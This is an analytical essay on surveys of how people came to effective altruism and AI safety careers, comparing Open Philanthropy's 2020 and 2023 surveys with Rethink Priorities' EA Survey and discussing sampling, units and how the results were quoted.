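Open Philanthropy asked separately how people had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas. The related ideas were mostly rationality and Bostrom's work on threats to humanity's survival, and occasionally futurist writing such as Ray Kurzweil's. Rose labelled each answer with its source. About 15% of respondents got more than one label, either because they couldn't say which source came first or because they had found two at about the same time. For example, a respondent might have read *Superintelligence* and separately come across 80,000 Hours' website.

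Personal contact was the largest category, as it was among the newest recruits in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. About a quarter of Open Philanthropy's respondents were introduced mainly by a friend, partner or relative. The figure rises to 36% (79 of 217) if it includes those for whom such a person played any part, even if only by a passing recommendation. Open Philanthropy found that no one person had introduced more than two respondents.

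The other sources included:

- **80,000 Hours.** Everyone in this category had found its website, and nobody had started with its other programmes. Four people had been searching the web for careers that do good, two had followed a friend's recommendation, and many did not say or could not remember how they got there.
- **Local and university groups.** Most often, the respondent had gone to one of the group's events. Others had seen it on a mailing list, at a student fair or in the university's list of clubs.
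- **MacAskill's work.** *Doing Good Better* had introduced about twice as many people as his podcast interviews had.
- **Classes.** All but one of these were at university, and all but one were in philosophy. Two respondents had taken Singer's own class at Princeton.
- ***Wait But Why*.** Respondents mentioned its posts on superintelligent machines and on choosing a career. The blog had introduced half as many people as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks its members to pledge a tenth of their income to charity.
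- **LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.** Rose counted these separately.

These categories are small, so their order could easily be due to chance. About 4% of respondents, roughly nine people, had first encountered the ideas in a class. A commenter calculated that the true figure could plausibly be between 2.1% and 7.7%.

Rose was surprised that classes had introduced more people to the ideas than Bostrom's work or Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. Bostrom's writing is among the seven strongest influences on respondents' careers, so a count of first exposures would badly underrate it. People seem to have heard of the ideas elsewhere and then read Bostrom, whose writing changed what they did about them.

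Thirteen respondents (6%) described discovering two communities independently, such as LessWrong and the charity recommender GiveWell, without realising that they were connected. Rose thinks the true number is much higher, because nobody had asked respondents about it. Losing one of the two sources might have made little difference to these people, since the other was already leading them in much the same direction.

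Respondents were typically students when they first heard of the ideas, at a median age of 20 and a mean of a little over 21. Of those who answered, 27% were 18 or younger, and 9% were 16 or younger. Weighting made little difference to these ages. Most respondents wished they had heard of them sooner, at about 16 on average.

Open Philanthropy also asked for advice on reaching people "very, very similar to you" who had not yet encountered the ideas. Rose's first impression was that the answers differed a lot. No single kind of outreach stood out as one everybody wanted.

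## The 2023 repeat survey and the age of the influences it records

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 and got 329 responses, about 50% more than in 2020. Bergal published the main results three years later in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post that urges more people to take up field-building. The results take up one table and a few paragraphs, whereas Rose wrote seven posts about the 2020 survey. Bergal leaves out details such as the response rate and the share of respondents who worked on AI.

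All the respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. Some worked at AI companies, some worked at organisations specialising in AI safety research, AI policy or capacity-building, and others were promising people early in their careers.

### What respondents named

One part of the survey asked people to list, unprompted, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path. They could write anything, and their answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". Open Philanthropy then sorted the answers by hand into categories that Bergal calls "somewhat subjectively decided".

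Of the 329 respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The table lists the most common answers and a few of the rarer ones. The last column is based on the assumption that everyone gave four answers, or 1,316 in all.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of respondents | Estimated share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% | 6.2% |
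| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | 5.0% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% | 2.9% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | 2.8% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% | 1.1% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% | 1.1% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% | 0.9% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% | 0.9% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% | 0.7% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% | 0.5% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% | 0.5% |
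| AI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% | 0.4% |

The 60% comes to about 197 people. University groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences got 186 mentions in total, so they account for at most 186 people. The number is surely lower, because some people will have named more than one of the three, such as active members of student groups, who are likely to book careers calls. Smaller grantees must therefore account for a fair part of the 60%.

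Few respondents credited programmes that taught only AI safety. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, ran bootcamps on machine learning and on working out what happens inside AI models, and BlueDot Impact ran an online course called AI Safety Fundamentals. Together with SERI MATS, these got 18 mentions, so at most 5% of respondents credited any of them. AI-specific outreach as a whole may have done more, because some of the university groups were AI safety clubs, which Bergal counts together with the effective altruism groups.

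The order of the smaller influences means almost nothing, since two more mentions would have put AI Safety Fundamentals ahead of MATS. Even the order at the top is uncertain. In a random sample of 329 people, the margin of error is about five percentage points for a result of 25% and about four for a result of 20%, so chance could have put university groups ahead of 80,000 Hours.

This sample was not random either. Open Philanthropy found respondents in what Bergal calls an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Staff at a fellowship who suggest names will probably think first of its own graduates, who are more likely than most people to credit the fellowship. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind, and 14 respondents named Open Philanthropy itself.

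Both problems would tend to push the 60% up. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she doesn't describe the corrections, and the published percentages come from simple counts.

### Counting people and counting answers

Bergal reports the percentage of respondents who named an influence. For the 2020 survey, Rose reported the percentage of answers that named it, which gives a much smaller number for the same result. For example, the 82 people who named a university group are 25% of Bergal's respondents, but they gave only about 6% of the answers. Comparing Bergal's percentages with Rose's without converting them would make influences seem to have become about four times as strong in three years.

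A share of answers can also be converted to a share of respondents. The 217 respondents in 2020 gave 867 answers, almost exactly four each, so 1% of the answers is about nine answers, which corresponds to about 4% of the respondents.

The comparison is only approximate. If people in 2023 gave three and a half answers on average, university groups would account for 7% of all answers. Someone who listed both the podcast and a careers call from 80,000 Hours would count once among the people and twice among the answers. Rose also split the credit for some answers, and Bergal doesn't say whether anyone did the same in 2023.

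The 60% figure shrinks in the same way. If each of the 197 people had named exactly one of the funder's grantees, grantees would have made up 15% of all answers. If instead each answer had a one-in-five chance of being a grantee, 59% of people giving four answers would have named at least one (1 − 0.8⁴). So 60% is about what you would expect if Open Philanthropy had funded about a fifth of the influences people credited, and the rest were partners, jobs, books and so on.

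For this reason the 60% is not comparable with the 45–50% that Rose linked to effective altruism in 2020. Rose's figure is a share of answers, and it includes everything connected with the movement, regardless of who funded it.

### What the two surveys allow you to compare

Some comparisons are still possible despite the change of unit. In both 2020 and 2023, respondents named local and university groups and 80,000 Hours more than any other organisation or meeting place. Conferences seem to have been named more often in 2023. In 2020 fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, or 7%, listed CEA, which got most of its credit from EA Global and EAGx. In 2023 the conferences alone had 12%. They may have become more influential, or Open Philanthropy may have found more of its respondents through people who go to conferences.

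The share of answers crediting recognisable influences also looks similar in the two surveys. Bergal's full table has 25 separate influences with 426 mentions, or about 32% of the estimated number of answers. In 2020 the 34 listed influences accounted for about 26%. The figures would be closer still if Bergal's table did not have the advantage of taking its categories from the answers themselves, whereas Open Philanthropy drew up the 2020 list before seeing any answers.

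Writing's share also held steady. The seven authors and blogs in the full table received 106 of the 426 mentions, or about 25%. In 2020, books, blogs and other writing received 20–30% of the credit among listed influences.

A more detailed comparison is risky because Rose's main table ranks influences by weighted share, while Bergal's counts every respondent equally. Rose warns that the unweighted order looks fairly different. OpenAI did well in 2020 because its employees had high weights, but it does not appear in the 2023 table. Perhaps fewer people credited it, or it might have reappeared if the same advisers had weighted the 2023 respondents.

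The wording also changed. The 2020 question was about the good people expected to do, and the 2023 question was about their career path, so help people received after joining the field, such as from a good manager, was more likely to count in 2020.

FHI and CFAR show how hard it is to interpret a change in rank. Without weights, CFAR came fourth in 2020 and FHI fifth. In 2023 FHI was joint thirteenth, and CFAR was missing from the table. Both may have lost influence, but fewer than 16 people named each of them in 2020, so a slightly different set of invitations could have changed the order.

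The published figures also can't show whether university groups became more important. When Open Philanthropy counted top factors in 2020, it combined student clubs and city groups. The 2023 table has one row for university groups and another, with 22 mentions, called "Broad group". Bergal doesn't explain what the second row includes, so readers can't rebuild the 2020 category from the table.

### How "60%" became "over 60%"

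80,000 Hours uses the 2023 result in a guide that recommends field-building as a career. The guide describes a survey of "several hundred people in the field", of whom "over 60% cited a specific fieldbuilding project" as one of the most important factors in choosing their path.

The word "over" makes little difference, because the exact figure is 60.2% if 198 people named a grantee and 59.9% if 197 did. Bergal gave feedback on drafts of the guide, so 80,000 Hours may have known the unrounded number.

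"A specific fieldbuilding project" is a bigger change. Bergal counted only projects her team was funding, so the 60% leaves out people who credited a project with a different backer, and the share who fit the guide's description could be higher. But readers will probably imagine a particular course or retreat, when the most common answer covers many separate student clubs and the next is 80,000 Hours as a whole. The guide doesn't mention that its own publisher came second, or that the publisher receives money from the funder that ran the survey.

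Some respondents were not yet in the field, because Open Philanthropy had included promising people who were only likely to enter it.

The missing survey date could mislead readers most. The guide begins with the field's growth between 2017 and 2025 and cites the survey as evidence that field-building caused much of it. But Open Philanthropy ran the survey in 2023, so nobody who joined in 2024 or 2025 could have answered. 80,000 Hours itself thinks some of the growth came from the surge of public interest in AI. A footnote refers readers to the career stories in Bergal's post, but the guide repeats none of her warnings about the sample or its age.

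The 2023 survey covered 329 people, chosen by a funder, who worked on catastrophic risks or might later do so. Of these, 60% named something the funder had paid for among the four main influences on their careers.

### How old the influences are

Bergal says that the 2023 survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and warns against treating it as up-to-date evidence. Similarly, Rose thought that most of the effects in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018. The two surveys therefore provide little evidence about 2019 and none about the period after 2023.

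The delay arises because a funder can't survey people it has not noticed. As of 2020, Open Philanthropy had often taken two to four years to notice people after they first heard of the ideas. The commenter from the EA Survey added that only 20% of that survey's respondents who worked for effective altruism organisations had joined the movement after 2017.

A student might join a club in the autumn of 2020, spend a year going to its discussions, do a summer fellowship in 2022 and start a research job early in 2023, in time for the survey. Bergal's readers would learn in 2026 that she credited her club. By then everyone who ran it in 2020 would probably have graduated, and 80,000 Hours notes that university groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. A grantmaker deciding whether to support the club today would learn more by visiting it than from the survey.

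Some of the influences had disappeared before the results were published. Seven respondents named the FTX Foundation, as many as named Redwood's bootcamps. The foundation was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. FHI, with nine mentions, closed two years before Bergal's post. The period was also unusual because the pandemic stopped most in-person events for part of it.

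The delay also disadvantages new programmes. BlueDot has existed only since 2021, and MATS was still a pilot for part of the period the survey mostly covers. Few of their graduates could have found work and come to a funder's attention by 2023. Six mentions for MATS may be a poor result or a very good one, depending on how many of its graduates were among the 329, which Bergal doesn't report. Student clubs and 80,000 Hours had been recruiting for years, so far more people could credit them.

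The influences respondents described in 2023 seem more recent than those in the 2020 survey, at about one to three years old compared with mostly two to five. People may have been moving into the field faster. Or Open Philanthropy may have reached newer people because it got names from the programmes that had just taught them, whereas in 2020 it had relied on advisers who needed time to get to know someone.

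### People who joined after 2022

Bergal still expects the broad kinds of influence to matter: groups, writing and videos, training programmes, and events. But she thinks that since about 2023 newcomers have more often found AI safety without going through effective altruism. If so, the 2023 survey's large share for effective altruism conferences may be out of date, and its 2% for MATS even more so.

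This is Bergal's impression as a grantmaker, and she gives no figures for it. The 2023 survey can't test it because the change she describes began at about the time of the survey.

The supply of AI-specific material and training has grown. Bergal's examples of popular recent work include *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the race to build superhuman AI; *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how that race might go; and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All three appeared after the survey. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 as fellows in other kinds of work. That is seven times as many people as answered the 2023 survey.

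BlueDot's numbers also suggest a change. Only five respondents in 2023 named its online course, but by 80,000 Hours' counts, BlueDot graduates with full-time jobs in AI safety would now equal nearly the whole field in 2025. That share is hard to believe, so the two counts probably use different definitions or the field has grown a lot since. Even so, a course like this must now be a common step into the field.

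It need not be a decisive step, and some graduates might leave it out of their top four. Enrolment and job figures are more recent than the survey, but they don't include the graduates' own accounts of what influenced them.

The alternative is to rely on the impressions of people who meet newcomers, which can differ greatly from the survey results. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, quotes the researcher John Wentworth on an essay that Yudkowsky published in April 2022. In it, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI now expected to fail and would aim to "die with dignity". Wentworth says he would not be surprised if most people who entered AI alignment research in the following year did so mainly because of the essay. Many newcomers had told him they hadn't realised how bad things looked, or had assumed that MIRI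 had the problem under control.

In the 2023 survey, only 11% of respondents named any of Yudkowsky's writing. This doesn't refute Wentworth, because anyone who changed career after reading the essay in the summer of 2022 would have been very new to the field when Open Philanthropy was looking for respondents. But Wentworth was generalising from occasional conversations, and people who seek out an alignment researcher to talk to are more likely than most to read LessWrong. A survey of people who joined the field in 2022 could easily settle the question.

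Such a survey might not need to wait as long as the earlier ones did. A commenter on Bergal's post argues that people, including some university students, now often do useful work less than a year after getting involved. If so, funders would notice newcomers sooner. But people can still know about the ideas for much longer than that before acting on them. Hobbhahn, for example, was given *Superintelligence* in 2015 and began safety research in 2022.

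## The EA Survey: how people hear of effective altruism and get involved

Rethink Priorities' EA Survey is open, so it can include people no funder has noticed yet. A student who discovers effective altruism in the spring can describe how it happened later that year. However, most respondents are not AI safety workers. Some have only read a few articles, and many mainly give money to charity.

The survey began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, a wiki entry on the movement's forum. That year, 2,408 people took it, but fewer than half gave enough data to use, and 813 of those considered themselves part of the movement. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports 2,513 valid responses. Rethink Priorities collected 2,166 in 2020 and 3,567 in 2022.

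The number of respondents fell to 2,078 in 2024, 42% fewer than in 2022. A commenter suspected that recent scandals had driven away left-wing members. Rethink Priorities then tracked individual respondents from 2022 to 2024 and found no sign that left-wing respondents were more likely to stop taking the survey, but this does not explain why the total fell.

Because of the drop in respondents, a group's percentage can rise while its number of people falls. 80,000 Hours introduced 13.5% of respondents to the movement in 2022 and 15.8% in 2024, but if everyone answered the question, those figures represent about 480 and 330 people. Neither the percentages nor the counts show whether 80,000 Hours was recruiting more or fewer people, since many respondents in both years had joined long before.

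### Who takes the survey

Rethink Priorities distributes the survey through other organisations' websites, newsletters and emails, and respondents can share a link with friends. In 2024, 29% of respondents came from an email sent directly to them, 19% from 80,000 Hours and 15% from Astral Codex Ten, the blog that succeeded Slate Star Codex. The main part of the survey takes about ten minutes. Respondents are not paid, but one chosen at random can give a $1,000 prize to a charity.

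Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by comparing it with a census. If half of a country's adults are women but only a third of the respondents are, pollsters give each woman's answers more weight. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that this is impossible for effective altruism because nobody has a census of the movement. Estimates of the number of active members range from about 4,700 to 13,000.

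The survey's results can vary a lot depending on how respondents reached it. In 2020, men made up 59% of the respondents who used a link shared by someone else, and 83% of those whom Rethink Priorities emailed because they had taken the previous survey and agreed to hear about the next. Rethink Priorities can measure how much a result varies between these groups, but it can't tell which group's result is most accurate.

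In an *EA Survey 2019* report on the movement's size, Rethink Priorities estimated that the survey had reached around 40% of several highly engaged groups. An informal poll at the Oxford offices of CEA, 80,000 Hours and FHI gave 39%. People who have only read a few articles are probably much less likely to answer, so the survey is a better guide to committed members than to everyone who has had contact with the movement.

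### The engagement scale

To tell these people apart, Rethink Priorities asks respondents to place themselves on a five-point scale:

| Level | What it means | Examples given to respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Has heard of effective altruism but doesn't engage with it | |
| 2. Mild | Has seen a few articles, videos or events | Five hours on 80,000 Hours' website |
| 3. Moderate | Has engaged with several, and sometimes considers the principles when choosing a career or a charity | Subscribing to the 80,000 Hours podcast, or regularly going to a local group |
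| 4. Considerable | Has engaged extensively, and often considers the principles | Attending EA Global, or applying for careers coaching |
| 5. High | Relies heavily on the principles, and is heavily involved in the community | Leading a group full time, or working at an effective altruist organisation |

Rethink Priorities then counts levels 4 and 5 as highly engaged and the rest as less engaged.

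Highly engaged respondents often say that EA Global helped them get involved. A commenter on Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* (2023) asked whether this finding was circular, since the engagement scale gives attending EA Global as an example of considerable engagement. Rethink Priorities replied that attendance and high engagement overlapped only loosely. In 2020, just over 45% of highly engaged respondents had never been to the conference, and nearly a third of those who had been were not highly engaged.

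Rethink Priorities also built a second measure by counting the activities each person had taken part in, and it gave almost the same results. This largely resolves the concern about the wording, but it doesn't show whether conferences make people more committed or attract people who already are.

### How people first heard of the movement in 2024

Respondents pick one of about 20 options for where they first heard of effective altruism. In 2024, 17.9% chose a personal contact, 15.8% chose 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% chose a book, article or blog post. Astral Codex Ten and local or university groups had about 8% each.

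Of the 201 people who explained what they meant by a personal contact, 35% mentioned a friend and 17% a family member or partner. Another 13% named a particular person, usually someone well known in the movement. Of the 111 who named a book, 30% named MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and 21% Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. In 2022, Sleegers and Moss found that people who came through 80,000 Hours had most often been searching on their own, for example for "ethical careers".

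Respondents can pick only one source, even when several played a part. One commenter had barely heard of the movement when a fellow philosophy student suggested coming to an EA Global conference. This could count as a personal contact or as a conference. Similarly, someone whose friend sent them a link to 80,000 Hours could pick either the friend or the site. In 2019, 17% of the people who picked 80,000 Hours and explained how they had found it mentioned a personal contact, so the survey understates how often personal contacts are involved.

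### What helped them get involved

Rethink Priorities also asks which factors were important for getting involved, and respondents can tick as many as they like. In 2024 they ticked 3.7 on average. The most common were 80,000 Hours (59%), personal contact (45%), GiveWell (34%) and effective altruism groups (31%).

Some programmes introduce few people to effective altruism but help many more get involved later. In 2019, only 0.2% of respondents had discovered the movement through EA Global, but about 10% said the conference had been important for getting involved. For Giving What We Can, the figures were 2.5% and 25%. A funder who looked only at first encounters would therefore underestimate the conference's value.

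Many respondents reach the survey through 80,000 Hours' links, which could inflate its figures, so Rethink Priorities recalculated the 2024 results without those respondents. The share who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called it important fell from 59% to 53%. It still ranked first for importance, but dropped from second to third among the ways people first heard of the movement.

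This correction goes too far, because people whom 80,000 Hours has helped are more likely to read its newsletter. The true figures probably lie between the corrected and uncorrected ones. The same test makes a bigger difference for Astral Codex Ten, as the share of people calling it important fell from 25% to 17%.

The differences by engagement are larger than any of these adjustments. This table gives the share of respondents in 2024 who called each factor important:

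| Factor | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62% | 56% |
| Personal contact | 61% | 27% |
| Effective altruism group | 41% | 19% |
| A book | 36% | 18% |
| GiveWell | 31% | 38% |
| EA Global | 25% | 3% |
| EAGx | 23% | 5% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 21% | 31% |

Almost equal shares of the two groups credited 80,000 Hours, but highly engaged respondents were more than twice as likely to credit people they had met. Friends may turn a mild interest into a commitment, or people who are committed for other reasons may spend more time at meetings and make more friends there.

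The gap was much smaller for first encounters. Personal contacts had introduced 20% of highly engaged respondents and 16% of less engaged ones, while groups had introduced 10% and 6%. Where someone first hears of effective altruism seems to only weakly predict how engaged they become.

Answers also varied by when people joined. In the 2024 survey, 80,000 Hours had introduced about a quarter of the newest members, but a smaller share of those who joined earlier. Early members were more likely to have been introduced by GiveWell, LessWrong or Giving What We Can. GiveWell made up about 15% of the factors that the earliest members ticked as important, but only 5% of those the newest members ticked. Rethink Priorities uses shares of ticks here because newcomers have had less time to come across things and so tick fewer boxes.

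These comparisons cover only people who were still involved when they answered the survey. If early recruits from one source left the movement more often than those from other sources, the comparisons will understate that source's contribution.

### How much of this was outreach?

Rethink Priorities read 1,196 written accounts of first encounters in 2024 and sorted them by whether the movement had gone looking for the person:

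- **Active outreach (31.2%).** Someone had promoted effective altruism directly, for example through an advertisement, a student group, or a well-known member's talk or podcast appearance.
- **Passive outreach (24.0%).** The respondent had found something the movement had made but wasn't promoting to them at the time, such as a career guide that turned up in a web search.
- **Neither (44.8%).** This group includes people who had heard from a friend or read about the movement in an ordinary newspaper.

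Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the boundaries are unclear. For example, a reader might find a book in a shop without knowing that the author's supporters had worked hard to get it there. Many accounts also combined several sources or gave few details.

Some of the 45% of recruits classed as "neither" might not have arrived without spending on outreach. For example, if an advertisement leads Priya to 80,000 Hours and she then tells her brother about it, Priya counts as active outreach and her brother as neither, although he would not have heard about it without the advertisement. Rethink Priorities did not count friends as outreach because it saw their conversations as the movement's background growth through social networks.

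The figure also covers only the first encounter. Someone in the "neither" group may later have joined a funded fellowship and attended conferences. A funder can reasonably conclude that many people first hear of effective altruism from friends or the press, but not that its own programmes matter to only 55% of recruits.

### Ten years of change

The main ways people come to effective altruism have changed a great deal since the survey began. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of it on LessWrong, more than from any other source. By 2019 this had fallen to about 10%, and it has been in single figures since. The share who called LessWrong important for getting involved fell from 44% in 2014 to about 20% in 2017 and has stayed near that level.

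80,000 Hours went the other way. In 2014 and 2015 it had introduced only 3–5% of respondents, and about 20% called it important. The table shows its growth since 2019, next to the figures for personal contact:

| Survey | First heard from 80,000 Hours | First heard from a personal contact | Called 80,000 Hours important | Called personal contact important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.6% | 14% | 47.8% | 34.8% |
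| 2020 | 12.8% | 16.3% | 50.7% | 35.4% |
| 2022 | 13.5% | 22.6% | 58.0% | 44.0% |
| 2024 | 15.8% | 17.9% | 59.2% | 45.0% |

Changes from one survey to the next are less reliable than the trend over the decade, because different organisations promoted the survey in different years and Rethink Priorities sometimes changed the list of answers. 80,000 Hours' importance roughly tripled in ten years. Changes in who promoted the survey are unlikely to explain all of that increase, because removing everyone who had used 80,000 Hours' link lowered the 2024 figure by only six points.

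A source's share can fall without the source becoming worse at attracting people. When a commenter asked how GiveWell and Giving What We Can could reverse their decline, Rethink Priorities looked at how many respondents each had introduced. GiveWell's numbers had stayed similar from year to year while other sources grew. Giving What We Can's numbers had fallen from their peak, partly because its local chapters became effective altruism groups in about 2017, so people whom a chapter would once have introduced are now counted under groups.

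Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on building the longtermist side of the movement, and that 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022. If the fastest-growing source is also the one spending most on growth, its rise shows that spending can bring people in, but not that an extra dollar would do more there than at a student club, since the survey has no data on costs.

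In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping people work on the risks of very advanced AI. A staff member guessed that it would therefore bring somewhat fewer people into effective altruism. Rethink Priorities expected the number of people who first hear of the movement through 80,000 Hours to fall by less than 30% by the next survey, because about half of these people had found 80,000 Hours on their own. A commenter doubted this, since someone who searches for an ethical career and finds only AI jobs may look elsewhere.

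### Podcasts and Sam Harris

Podcasts suddenly became a more common introduction to effective altruism. They had introduced 15.2% of the people who joined in 2020, about twice the figure for all respondents that year. The growth came largely from one presenter, Sam Harris, an American writer who hosts the podcast *Making Sense*. Rethink Priorities attributed 59% of the podcast introductions to him, or roughly 9% of the year's new members.

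Harris interviewed MacAskill in 2016 and again in 2020, when Harris also publicly took Giving What We Can's pledge. A commenter described a lot of behind-the-scenes work by Giving What We Can, so some of the credit respondents gave to podcasts belongs to a charity they might not have thought to mention.

Harris still accounted for 63% of the podcasts that respondents named in 2022, and for about half in 2024. Men made up 87% of these listeners in 2022, and 54% of the listeners were highly engaged. Podcasts introduced a smaller share of the people who joined after 2022.

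The 2020 podcast figures depended on a sympathetic presenter with a very large audience, and money can't easily produce another one. Most podcasts had introduced hardly anybody, so the category could mislead a funder into paying for more of them.

### What helped people do good, and whom they met

Rethink Priorities separately asks respondents what most increased their ability to have a positive impact. In 2020, they could choose up to three factors, with no time limit. Personal contact was the most common choice at 39%, followed by 80,000 Hours' website at 37%, GiveWell at 32%, and groups at 26%.

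In 2024, respondents could choose any number of factors, but only from the previous 12 months. Personal contact was still the most common choice, at 42%. 34% chose at least one of 80,000 Hours' services, 23% chose EA Global or EAGx, 19% chose GiveWell and 18% chose groups. The wording had changed, so the drop for groups doesn't show that they had become less useful.

The overall ranking combines two groups that answered quite differently. Among highly engaged respondents in 2024, 61% chose personal contact and 36% chose the conferences, but only 11% chose GiveWell. Among less engaged respondents, 29% chose GiveWell and 18% chose personal contact. A monthly donor can do more good by reading a list of recommended charities, while a researcher is more likely to need colleagues. The highly engaged respondents' answers are therefore more useful to anyone interested in AI safety.

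In 2020 Rethink Priorities also asked what had harmed people's involvement in the movement. Well over half chose none of the listed factors. Among the rest, the most common choices were personal contact (13%) and 80,000 Hours (10%), which also led the list of helpful factors. Rethink Priorities suggests that this is partly because so many people had come across them. The newsletter, by contrast, rarely helped people much and almost never harmed them.

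Respondents could also say what had led to a valuable new personal connection in the past year. In 2020, other personal contacts and groups came well ahead of the conferences. By 2024 the conferences led with 32%, just ahead of personal contacts (31%) and groups (28%). The pandemic may explain part of the change.

The share of respondents who said none of the options had brought them a new connection rose from 12% in 2020 to 19% in 2022 and 31% in 2024. In 2024 it was 55% among less engaged respondents and 13% among the highly engaged. Many people who count themselves as part of the movement evidently have little personal contact with it.

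Good ratings from people who have used a programme are also a poor guide to whether to expand it. In 2020 Rethink Priorities asked how various factors had affected people's chances of staying involved, and those who had encountered each factor gave overwhelmingly positive answers. But people tend to avoid what they expect to dislike, and those who had left after a bad experience were not there to answer. The ratings therefore don't show whether people who stayed away from a discussion group, for example, would enjoy it.

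### How close the respondents are to AI safety workers

Rethink Priorities breaks down its results on getting involved by gender, race and engagement, but not by job, so there are no separate results for AI safety workers. An *EA Survey 2019* report on engagement gives some idea of how many respondents might be AI safety workers. It found that 10% of respondents worked at an effective altruist organisation and another 13% had done so in the past. But those organisations include charities that fight malaria and improve the lives of farmed animals, and some AI safety researchers work at universities or AI companies.

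In 2024, 29% of respondents said their main way of doing good was to work full time on a cause they thought important. The figure was 42% among highly engaged respondents and 12% among the others. Highly engaged respondents also gave AI risks a higher priority. They are the closest match to AI safety workers in the published results, but more than half of them do good mainly in other ways, and those who work full time on a cause are spread over many causes.

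Breaking the results down by cause gives slightly better evidence about AI safety workers. In the 2018 survey, 26% of people who favoured AI or other work on the long-term future had first heard of the movement on LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. Rethink Priorities found that other sources had slightly lower shares in this group but otherwise differed little. LessWrong's share may therefore have fallen less among people who care about AI than in the survey as a whole. Even in this group, most people think AI is important but don't work on it.

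The survey also describes how people joined effective altruism, which many did before they became interested in AI. About 60% of longtermists in an earlier round had previously prioritized another cause. Such a person might have been persuaded to care about effective charity by *Doing Good Better* in 2016, and to work on AI by conversations at a conference in 2019. The EA Survey would record the book as the first encounter, and perhaps both as important for getting involved, but it would not show which one changed the person's career.

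According to *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (2024), respondents generally said that the movement's abstract principles had mattered more to them than particular causes when they got involved. When Rethink Priorities asked whether they would still have joined if the movement had paid little attention to the causes they cared about most at the time, 57% thought they probably would have and 32% thought they probably wouldn't have. An organisation that drops global health from its message could therefore lose people who would later have moved on to AI safety.

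### The two 2020 surveys compared

In 2020, Rethink Priorities' EA Survey and a survey by Open Philanthropy both asked people how they had first come across the ideas of effective altruism. The broad patterns were similar, which is reassuring because the two organisations chose their respondents differently. Personal contact was the most common answer in both surveys, given by about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's respondents and 16% of the EA Survey's.

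Part of this gap comes from the difference in method. EA Survey respondents chose a single answer, while Rose sorted written accounts by hand. Someone whose friend had sent them a podcast might pick "podcast" in the EA Survey, while Rose might decide from the full account that the friend had mattered more.

The rest of the difference between the two surveys probably has to do with how engaged their respondents were. Open Philanthropy's respondents were deeply involved in the movement, and highly engaged people in the EA Survey are also more likely to name a personal contact. When Rethink Priorities looked only at its most engaged respondents, the differences shrank.

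Podcasts, by contrast, were more common in the EA Survey (about 7%) than in Open Philanthropy's (2%), mostly because of timing. Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had discovered the ideas by 2015, before Harris first interviewed MacAskill, and the survey largely missed recent recruits. Among EA Survey respondents who had joined before 2017, only 3% had come through a podcast. That is close to Open Philanthropy's 2%, since one percentage point of its 217 respondents is about two people.

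Timing may also explain why LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel had introduced a somewhat larger share of Open Philanthropy's respondents, since LessWrong was a more common way into the movement in its early years. The survey's longtermist focus would also raise that share, because people who care about AI are more likely to have come that way.

About 4% of Open Philanthropy's respondents and 2% of the EA Survey's were introduced to effective altruism by a class. This is the least certain of the differences between the surveys. One commenter estimated that, allowing for chance, the EA Survey's figure could be as high as 2.5% and Open Philanthropy's as low as 2.1%, so the ranges overlap slightly. Without the two people who had taken Singer's class, Open Philanthropy's figure would be about 3%. Open Philanthropy's respondents were also far more likely to have studied at a top university,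 where such a class may be easier to find.

The two surveys also report different median ages, but for different events. Open Philanthropy's respondents first learned of the ideas at a median age of 20, while Rethink Priorities found a median age of 24 for getting involved in the movement. The same person could easily fit both figures by reading Singer as a student and joining a local group after a few years at work.

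## Smaller surveys, interviews and career stories from AI safety

The large surveys mix AI safety workers with other people. A few smaller studies asked only people in AI safety. Even the largest of these got only about 120 answers per question, and several asked about something other than what brought people into the field. But some include details that percentages leave out, such as the order of events and who happened to be present.

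### Eleven researchers

The interview study from about 2022 addressed the question most directly. An interviewer working on a project at Nonlinear, an effective altruist organisation, talked to eleven AI safety researchers and wrote a paragraph about each one's path. The interviewer looked for people with a variety of employers, roles and subfields. One of the eleven, Vael Gates, did not want to count as an AI safety researcher.

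All eleven had studied a STEM subject, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of a doctorate, and almost all the others had finished or were working on one. They all knew effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. This was probably not typical even then. A commenter from Anthropic replied that none of the company's technical staff had a doctorate in machine learning when they checked, though it had since hired two people who did.

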